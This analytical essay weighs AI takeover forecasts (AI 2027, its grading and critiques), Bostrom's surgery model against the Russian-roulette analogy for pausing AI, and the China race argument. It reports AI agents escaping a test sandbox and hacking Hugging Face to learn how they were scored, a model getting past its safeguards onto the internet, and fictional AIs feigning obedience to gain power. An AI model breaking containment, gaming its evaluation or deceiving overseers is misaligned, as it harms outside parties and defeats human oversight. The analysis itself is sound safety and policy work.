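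He is wrong about the jargon. *AI 2027* includes a technical explanation of neuralese and cites a 2024 Meta paper that tried the idea. However, it also says that no leading company is known to have put neuralese into its best models, probably because the gains were too small, and it forecasts that this will change by April 2027. The research supports the claim that this step is possible, but the plot requires it to happen soon. Readers can't see that difference in the prose, because the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging and would have made a badly supported step as readable as a well-supported one.

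Marcus also predicted that systems like Agent-1 would remain demos in need of debugging for years. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2025 announcement that its coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Marcus was more accurate in doubting that agents would be "great" at AI research by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that agents helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the research.

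He also thinks such stories speed up the race they warn about, by helping AI companies raise money and feeding the fears of hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry keeps him up at night a bit. But he argues that companies would find some other justification for what they already want to do, and that people can't avoid a danger nobody will discuss. Neither offers much evidence of how large the effect is, and the effect has no bearing on whether the story is likely.

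### The errors in the timeline model

One of the supporting forecasts predicted when AI would outperform the best human coders at lower cost. It relied partly on "time horizon" measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2025 titotal, the commenter who had objected to Soares's list of requirements, published a long critique of the forecasting model on LessWrong.

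One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption, in some of the model's runs, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months, twenty take 40, and infinitely many take only 45. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date less than four years away. The length of task AI can do today and the length it must reach to replace a programmer barely affect the forecast, though both should matter a great deal. If every doubling took 4.5 months, ten would take 45 months and twenty would take 90. In Sun's summary, titotal's wider complaint is that a scenario based on such a faulty model creates a dangerous illusion of certainty.

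Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. He denied that they overturned the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also challenged others to build a better model. In July 2025 the team's revisions made the model's median forecast a year and a half later, a large change for a forecast only a few years ahead. The team also replaced a graph of AI progress on the *AI 2027* website after finding a mistake in how they had drawn the curve.

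*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) returns to the episode. The original model had put Lifland's median for the arrival of superhuman coders at December 2028. He had forecast 2030 instead, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks that date looks more accurate.

The update also adds two methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other how much money the leading company earns. Both give dates similar to those from time horizons, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. But the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favored their existing views. Some inputs are also very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, whereas a METR study found a speedup of between 4% and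 20%, which METR thought was an underestimate.

Titotal's critique concerns the date of one early step. If it had shown that superhuman coders would arrive in 2040, that would have changed the likelihood of the later steps only by giving people more years to prepare.

### Whether concreteness exposes errors

AI 2027's main defense of its format is that dated claims, unlike vague ones, can turn out wrong. Titotal's critique supports this defense, since nobody could have found a mathematical error in a claim like "AI may be dangerous soon". AI 2027 also offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its authors' minds on an important forecast.

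Kokotajlo says that writing year by year also makes him notice new possibilities. In one practice game, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors for humans. Leaders could then prove that they were keeping a treaty, so they could make treaties that nobody would have trusted before. The detectors also exposed disloyal officials and set off a coup. He had not thought of any of this before the game.

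Kokotajlo also hopes that having many branching scenarios will dispel readers' illusion of certainty. Two people who have each written a scenario can find where their stories diverge and wait to see who is right. So far there are few scenarios to compare. The project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, but Kokotajlo told Sun that a contest had drawn only about 15 entries, most of them poor. He judged them largely on plausibility, and marked down one in which superintelligence arrived too suddenly and another in which a speech by the Pope led to global cooperation. A collection he selects this way will tend to resemble his own expectations. He has asked people who think AI will go well for detailed scenarios, and in mid-2025 he considered his team's own slowdown ending the most comprehensive one available.

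The project's blog has since published a rival story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026). Veld gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, because the real race looked that close at the start of the year.

### The record so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace in the story.

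| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The leader was 0 to 2 months ahead |

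The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Taking the 15 numerical predictions one by one gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories instead. The choice of forecast also matters, and someone could pick a comparison to praise or mock the forecast. METR's measurements were running at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the website.

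The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was behind schedule for a different reason. The group told a reader that its starting figure for early 2025 had been too high because it chose the figure before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027. The increase since February is not directly comparable, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the badly wrong ones about mid-2025 test scores. They called the "China Wakes Up" chapter for mid-2026 "more of a miss", since they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI projects or rushed to acquire chips for them. Two smaller details in that chapter were more accurate. China was about seven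 months behind the best American models, compared with six in the story, and still seemed to have about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

They also now make their forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer than before, but if a government or company slows development, a missed date will not show whether the forecast was wrong.

The AI Futures Project's blog listed no newer grading in late November 2026. Its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a deal between the major powers for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the approach to superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Because *Plan A* is a recommendation, events can't confirm or refute it in the way they can *AI 2027*.

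### What a fulfilled prediction shows

The exact story in *AI 2027* is already false, because no company had the lead the story gives OpenBrain and China didn't centralize its AI projects on schedule. The general route is still possible, and each step that happens makes the whole route more likely. If a route has four steps, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, its probability starts at about 6% and rises to 12.5% after the first step.

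But a story in which people keep control may start with the same step. If that step also had a 50% chance in the second story, that story's probability doubles too, and the takeover story becomes no more likely relative to it. A prediction that comes true favors one story over another only to the extent that the event was less likely under the other. The growth of coding agents counts against Marcus, who expected years of demos, but not against someone who expected equally fast progress and thinks developers will keep AI under control.

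Nearly all of the graded predictions are about money, computing power and AI capabilities, which people can agree on even if they disagree completely about takeover. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a similar record. In 2021 he foresaw AI that reasons step by step in text, American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. That is a good reason to listen to him about the pace of AI, but a weaker reason to trust him about the goals an AI like Agent-4 would have. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade claims about alignment the way they grade test scores, at least until something goes badly wrong.

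The same applies to failed predictions. China did not commit to the AI race on the story's schedule, but this lowers the chance of takeover only if takeover was likelier in futures where it did. It probably was slightly likelier, since Chinese competition is the main reason OpenBrain continues with Agent-4. But real American companies are much closer to each other in capability than those in the story, which could create the same pressure.

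### The Hugging Face incident

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) notes that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

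The attack on Hugging Face sounds like a scene from a takeover story, and it settles the doubt about whether AI agents would break into an outside company's systems without being told to. It is closer to Sable's story than to *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 stays in its datacenter because looking obedient will bring it more power. It doesn't resemble Sable's story closely, though, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and Sable would have been more careful.

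How much the incident should change a credence in takeover depends on which alternatives a person took seriously beforehand. The numbers here are invented.

| View | Credence before | Chance of such an incident if the view is true | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems break the limits people set, and eventually take over | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| AI systems break the limits people set, and people keep control | 40% | 30% | 73% |
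| AI systems stay within the limits people set | 50% | 3% | 9% |

Takeover rises from 10% to 18%, but it remains a quarter as likely as the second view, because the incident was equally likely under both. The whole increase comes from the fall in the third view's probability. Someone who had already ruled out the third view and split their credence between the other two in the same ratio would have put takeover at 20% before the incident and should still put it at 20% afterward.

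Evidence about whether developers' fixes keep working as models improve could separate the first two views. In September, another OpenAI model got past its safeguards and onto the internet. That probably counted slightly in favor of the first view, since repeated failures are less likely if people learn quickly from each one. Several years without another such incident would count in favor of the second, provided that people could tell well-behaved models from ones that had become better at hiding misbehavior.

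## Russian roulette or risky surgery: two analogies for the choice to pause

People who argue about a pause often use an analogy to convey both the probabilities and the stakes. The best known compares AI development to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, puts the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

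### What the roulette analogy assumes

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has used the roulette analogy repeatedly. At a press event in April 2024, he objected to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He made the comparison again in February 2026. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that he holds world leaders responsible for stopping the companies, because they can act together.

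In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, describe a deadlier version of the game, played using a revolver "with a live round in almost every chamber". They argue that nobody can control an AI that keeps improving itself, because control requires predicting what it will do, and only an equally intelligent being could predict that. Other critics of the industry talk about gambling more loosely. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

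The analogy makes several claims at once, and Bostrom's surgery changes all of them.

| Russian roulette | Kind of claim | Surgery for a fatal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the chance of death, which is one in six | Probability | The chance is uncertain, and a better surgeon could lower it |
| Someone who doesn't play is safe | Probability of death without the gamble (the baseline) | Someone who refuses the operation dies of the disease |
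| Surviving brings little or no benefit | Stakes | Surviving brings years of healthier life |
| In Russell's version, the people at risk never agreed to play | Legitimacy | The patient decides |

The one-in-six odds of Russian roulette, about 17%, fall within the range of 10 to 20% that the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives for AI wiping out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but above the median of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Hinton's range is a judgment that other experts dispute, unlike a revolver's odds, which anyone can check by counting chambers. The analogy also leaves open how often somebody pulls the trigger. Humanity's chance of surviving is 83% if one pull stands for the whole development of superintelligence, but if each new generation of models is another pull at the same odds, the chance of surviving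 four of them is only 48%.

Russian roulette looks foolish at any odds because not playing is safe and playing brings no benefit. Hunt and Yampolskiy say there is no hurry to develop superintelligence, which is true if people lose nothing important by waiting. Russell does acknowledge a benefit with the phrase "for private gain", but it goes to the companies, while everyone shares the risk.

The objection about consent doesn't depend on the odds. Someone who plays Russian roulette normally risks only his own life, but a company that exposed everybody to even a 1% chance of death for its own profit would have to explain what gave it the right to do so. A very large public benefit would not fully answer that question.

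Roulette also suggests that the only choices are to play or to walk away, which leaves out the option Russell prefers. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that merely slowing AI development would be like driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that opens once developers show that a system has the necessary safety properties, as makers of airplanes and medicines already must.

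### Bostrom's threshold

Bostrom agrees that launching superintelligence would be very dangerous, but he objects to the idea that people are safe without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. He thinks superintelligence could bring that improvement by curing diseases and reversing aging. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small but adds up, and the surgery could either kill them or give them many more years to live.

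His model takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%. Someone who kept that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that a launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

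(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival only has to exceed about 3%, so the risk x can be as high as about 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk if they could reduce it by waiting.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%. Bostrom also lets the quality of life improve, which raises the threshold just as extra years do.

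| Years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17% | 58% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The top row has the odds of Russian roulette. A player with 40 years left breaks even if surviving gains him eight more. If the prize is 1,400 years, he should play even with five of the six chambers loaded, because a one in six chance of 1,400 years is worth 233 years on average, more than the 40 he has. Even if Hunt and Yampolskiy persuaded Bostrom that the risk is 83%, the recommendation from his simple model would be the same.

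The 1,400 years looks like a statement about stakes, but it also contains a prediction. Superintelligence might leave humanity alive without curing aging, or the people who control it might keep the treatments for themselves. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a launch that everyone survives leads to 1,400 years of life, and that otherwise people still have 40. The average after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 25%. With a 10% chance of the long lives, it is 77%. A skeptic about the benefits can therefore reject the gamble at a risk that Bostrom would accept, even if they agree about the danger. (People may also find it hard to judge the two separately, since hearing about a technology's benefits can make it seem less risky.)

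Bostrom acknowledges that people don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even with a small bonus for winning. He models this with a standard formula for diminishing returns, in which a life of n years is worth n raised to the power 0.74. If everyone lived for exactly 40 years without superintelligence and exactly 1,400 with it, the formula would lower the threshold from 97% to about 93%. With only 20 extra years, the threshold would drop from 33% to 26%. This degree of risk aversion makes little difference when the potential gain is so large, though someone much more averse to risk would set a much lower threshold.

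### When to operate

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. A patient can wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first, and Bostrom models the same choice for AI. The average number of years that people alive today can expect is:

40 × (1 − s) + s × (1 − x) × 1,400

Here s is the share of them still alive at the launch, and x is the risk of catastrophe at that time. The first part of the formula counts the years people live before the launch, and the second part counts the years after it.

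Suppose the risk is 20% today. Launching immediately gives people an average of 1,120 years (80% of 1,400). With a yearly death rate of 2.5%, about 90.5% of them would still be alive after a four-year wait. (That rate is about three times today's, because the model gives everyone the same risk of death every year, whereas actual risk rises with age.) To make up for the deaths, the wait must raise the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to about 88% (80% divided by 0.905), so the risk must fall below about 12%. The years people live during the wait make almost no difference, because they average less than four.

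Whether four years would be enough depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Getting from 20% to 12% would take a fall of about 12% a year (a tenth or so of whatever risk remains, not 12 percentage points). If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
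|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A higher risk always justifies a longer wait, but faster safety progress can justify either a longer or a shorter one. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait for little extra safety. If it is very fast, researchers finish most of the work quickly, so a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

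Caring less about the distant future also favors waiting, because the long lives are then worth less compared with the risk of dying soon. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the 8-month wait in the table becomes about two and a half years. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after superintelligence is much better than life now, because impatient people then want the better life to start sooner.

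He also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they have to work on weaker ones and guess which safety methods will carry over. Once they have that system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first few weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. By this reasoning, halting the training of today's models could waste time that would be more useful later. But the plan assumes researchers can contain the system while they study it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also supposed to be isolated, and a more capable system would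 be harder to contain.

In another version of the model, researchers don't know how risky the system is and have to learn from tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence about whether the risk is 10% or 20%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would give the lower figure only a 53% chance after one pass. But a system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three tests in a row. The best plan is therefore a rule that bases the launch date on the test results, and no date fixed in advance can do as well.

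This is close to Russell's barrier, which also opens when the evidence is good enough, but the two differ in how safe the system must be before launch. ITU reports that Russell wants standards to require mathematical proof that a system will not cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission or hacking into critical infrastructure. Under Bostrom's rule, it can be best to launch while a substantial risk remains, because people keep dying while the tests continue.

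### Counting future generations

In Bostrom's model, the harm from waiting is almost entirely the deaths of people alive today. For someone who cares mainly about the long future of humanity, those deaths are still tragic, but other people will be born and humanity will carry on. The only risk a four-year wait poses to the long future is that something else wipes out humanity in the meantime.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considers a case in which that chance is 0.1% a year, or about 0.4% over four years. To justify a four-year wait, a 20% risk from AI would then have to fall only to about 19.7%, compared with 12% in Bostrom's model. Binder also assumes that the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait until that risk is about 1%, which would take 29 years from a starting point of 20%.

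| A 20% risk that falls 10% a year | Launch now | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 20% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Average years left for people alive today | 1,120 | 1,121 | 692 |
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 81% | 96% |

Everyone using this table has the same credences. Waiting 29 years raises humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, but about half of the people alive today would die before the launch. Russian roulette fits humanity as a whole, which has been fairly safe so far and can put the gun down, while risky surgery fits the people alive today, who each have a fatal condition.

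This is why Bostrom sees an emergency while Hunt and Yampolskiy can see no hurry. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that decisions about such risks should consider all of humanity's future, which might last billions of years. Bostrom knows that argument well, since he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for the long future if they made humanity's survival more likely. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyze the question from that perspective too, but left that analysis out because the paper was already so long.

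Binder points out that most people who decide when to launch will care more about their own survival, or the survival of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's. They will therefore accept more risk than is best for humanity. A company executive who hopes to benefit from the new medicine has a reason to launch years earlier than someone who is thinking about the next thousand generations.

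### Objections to the surgery analogy

Many of Bostrom's critics focus on his person-affecting assumption. They argue that his conclusion follows almost automatically once he counts only people alive today and assumes that only AI can save them. They also say that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to flourish, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they can understand.

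Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, and that philosophers often work out what one view implies before combining it with others. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He says in the paper that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but that people also want their parents to live, so these preferences may roughly cancel out.

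The critics are right that the result depends mostly on the assumption, as the difference between 8 months and 29 years shows. Most voters don't treat future people as equal to themselves, as Bostrom says, but someone can care much less about each future person than about a living one and still care a lot about extinction. Suppose she thinks that letting humanity die out would be as bad as losing half of the remaining years of everybody alive today. She would want to wait longer than Bostrom's model recommends, even if she believed nothing unusual about the distant future.

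Another objection is that Bostrom's test would allow a project almost nobody would support. In a footnote, he says that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A project certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then pass, because the average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42. His adjustment for diminishing returns would rule out this version but still allow killing 92%.

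Bostrom could answer that his model concerns a danger everyone shares, and that he never proposes sacrificing some people for others. But this difference matters less than it seems, because each person's chances would be the same if a lottery chose 3% of people to survive as in a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone. Someone who would accept those odds for herself can still refuse to force them on other people. That is a reason to ask for their consent, which a calculation of average lifespan can't account for. Bostrom does guard somewhat against drastic conclusions by writing that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

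A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but a launch would affect eight billion people who disagree with one another. The best time to launch also depends on how long a person expects to live. With a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years does best with an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another 70 years does best with a launch in a little over five years. Bostrom recognizes these conflicts, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

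In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. Bostrom's model shows when those people would gain years of life, but not that they would agree to the gamble. A pause would also override the wishes of some people, including terminally ill patients who would gladly take the risk. The cases aren't equivalent, since most people think killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure in time, but a pause would still harm some people.

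Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest a different treatment, brain preservation, for anyone hoping AI will save them from death. They think it offers better odds and puts nobody else at risk. Better medicine for aging would be another alternative, and Bostrom agrees that progress of this kind would justify waiting longer. If treatments were going to cut the death rate by 90% five years from now, people could wait 50 years for safer AI and run about the same risk of dying as in nine and a half years today. He considers this case less likely, and critics complain that he never estimates how likely it is. The surgery analogy is weakest here because it compares the operation only with no treatment.

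Some also object that the model has no outcome worse than death. A small group might keep control of superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Franzen, for one, worries less about AI killing everybody than about people using it to oppress and kill others. If such an outcome were likely enough, launching could be a bad gamble even if most people survived.

### Pauses that never end

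In Bostrom's timing model, a pause ends when someone decides to launch. He lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Research might move to the military, to secret projects or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

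A pause might also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would extend a temporary ban by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers worry that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination, so passing every test would not prove it safe. If governments adopted Russell's standard of mathematical proof, the pause might last for decades or longer. Hunt and Yampolskiy would probably not mind, since they think no proof is possible and that probabilities are not good enough when everyone's life is at stake. But people who call for a pause "until AI is safe" may mean a few years or forever, depending on when, or whether, they think AI can be made safe.

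Bostrom describes another way a pause could go on forever. People may decide every year to wait one more year, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if nobody changed their mind, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy. They would prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their replacements would want to wait too.

This risk depends on the type of pause. If a company uses its lead over competitors to take more precautions, the pause ends when one of them catches up. A strictly enforced international ban would be harder to evade, but if it outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere. Supporters of an international pause reply that it should not have a fixed length, and that governments can lift it when they agree that AI is safe or that the remaining risk is worth taking.

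For someone who cares mainly about the long future, this matters only if humanity needs superintelligence to reach a good one. If it does, a pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 16%. If people could flourish for millions of years without superintelligence, a permanent pause would be much less of a loss.

In an online discussion in November 2026, one participant described a related argument that civilization may be in better condition to build superintelligence now than in a few decades. If the current world order collapses, people might build it in the chaos that follows or lose the ability to build it at all, so a pause could forfeit their best chance. The participant found the argument reasonable but did not believe it, and a critic replied that such a collapse is unlikely within decades.

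The argument would still affect the timing if the chance of collapse were moderate. Suppose there is a 50% chance over the next century that something permanently ruins humanity's prospects, or about 0.7% a year. Replacing Binder's 0.1% with that figure shortens the best wait for the long future from 29 years to about 11, which is still much longer than the 8 months that is best for people alive today. The calculation treats every collapse as permanent, but a society that recovered after a century could try again.

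### If both sides agreed on the risk

Most of the numbers in this dispute are estimates that evidence could change. They include the risk from AI today, how fast safety research reduces it, how likely a successful launch is to lead to very long lives, and how likely a pause is to ever end. Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree with Bostrom about some of these, especially whether safety research can succeed at all.

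Learning the answers could bring the two sides together or push them further apart. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 20% today, and then learns that safety research reduces it by 90% a year. The best wait would be 1.3 years for people alive today and 2.7 years for the long future, so supporters of the two analogies could easily compromise on a short pause. If everyone instead learns that the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait drops to zero for people alive today and rises to 79 years for the long future.

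They can also agree on the facts about the baseline. Without some medical breakthrough, nearly everyone alive today will die within a century, and humanity will probably outlive them. Whether that makes the baseline dangerous depends on how someone weighs the people alive now against those who might come after them, which is a question about stakes. People who agreed on that could still disagree about who has the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

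## The race with China as an argument against pausing

One person can decide whether to play Russian roulette or have risky surgery, but China might keep developing AI even if the United States stopped. Many opponents of a pause say that Americans would then face the same dangers from AI, with a rival government controlling it.

### The argument and its steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thought racing could make AI safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is a year ahead of its rival can spend some of those months on extra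 safety work when its systems become most dangerous, while a country that is level would fall behind if it slowed down. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could use its strength to set up an international safety regime. On this view, a pause today would use up the lead too early, much as in Bostrom's timing model.

American officials have made the case more bluntly. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine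 months and concluded that "every month counts".

As an argument against pausing, this has four conjuncts.

| Claim | If the claim is false |
|---|---|
| China will carry on if the United States pauses | Neither country builds dangerous AI during the pause |
| China is close enough to overtake before the pause ends | The United States can pause and still be ahead |
| Whoever leads gains lasting power | The United States can catch up later |
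| An American lead is safer or better than a Chinese one | It matters much less who leads |

The four claims also make a coherent story, which supporters can tell as vividly as any takeover scenario. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine a news alert in late 2022 reporting that a Chinese company has unveiled a powerful language model and that American efforts are a year or two behind. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 to argue that democracies must lead in AI, and warns of an authoritarian victory that China wins using American computing power.

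Each step in the story helps to explain the next, which makes the story easy to believe. But someone who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. Readers who distrust *AI 2027* because it depends on so many events should be equally wary of this story, especially since fear of China is also one of the steps in *AI 2027*.

A low product doesn't refute the argument, though, because the chance needed to justify a decision depends on the stakes. Carlsmith's 5% didn't mean that people could ignore takeover, and a 41% chance of permanent domination by a hostile government would be an excellent reason not to pause.

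### A decision table with a rival in it

The race argument has a different baseline, based on the assumption that China will build advanced AI if the United States doesn't. The table below uses invented numbers, with catastrophe worth 0 and a good outcome worth 1.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Worth without a catastrophe | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States continues and leads | 20% | 1 | 0.80 |
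| The United States pauses and the pause holds | 10% | 1 | 0.90 |
| The United States pauses and China builds it anyway | 25% | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If q is the chance that China builds it anyway, pausing is better than continuing when:

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.375 × q > 0.8

This simplifies to 0.525 × q < 0.1, so q has to be below about 19%. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that China would go ahead should oppose this pause, even though it would halve the risk of catastrophe if it held.

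The limit depends heavily on the 0.5, the worth of a world that China leads and that survives.

| Worth of a surviving world led by China | A pause wins if the chance that China builds anyway is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 11% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1 (as good as one led by the United States) | 67% |

Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that China would build it anyway. One values a Chinese-led world at 0.5, so she gets 0.74 for the pause and opposes it. The other values it at 0.9, so he gets 0.83 and supports the pause. She may well explain her opposition by saying "China will never stop", which sounds like a forecast of nearly 100%, and he may respond with evidence that the Chinese government is more cautious than she thinks. But even if he persuades her to lower her 30% to 20%, she will still oppose the pause. They would make more progress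 by discussing what she thinks life would be like in a Chinese-led world.

A disagreement about forecasts can also look like a disagreement about values. Suppose two people agree that permanent Chinese domination would be worth 0.2 and that a temporary Chinese lead would do no harm, so it would be worth 1. If one of them thinks a lead has a 5 in 8 chance of becoming permanent, the expected value of a Chinese lead is 0.5. If the other thinks the chance is 1 in 8, it is 0.9. The two numbers differ only because they disagree about how likely a lead is to last.

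The first row of the table also overstates the value of racing, because it assumes that a country that keeps going will win. If there is a 10% chance that China wins anyway, continuing is worth only 0.76, and the limit for q rises from 19% to 27%. If the United States always wins but hurrying raises its own risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, the limit becomes 38%. Rendall and colleagues warn of both dangers. They also warn that the race could start a war, which the table leaves out. A country that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

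### Whether China would carry on

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, denies that there is good evidence of a race to superintelligence. In *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the idea that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't seem to be racing, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy and control of technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation, and that industries with inside knowledge have exaggerated foreign threats before.

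That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about Beijing's plans, though the threat could still be real. It is weak evidence that China would stop, because the argument against pausing doesn't require China to be racing. Chinese companies might reach superintelligence just by improving their products every few months, as American companies could.

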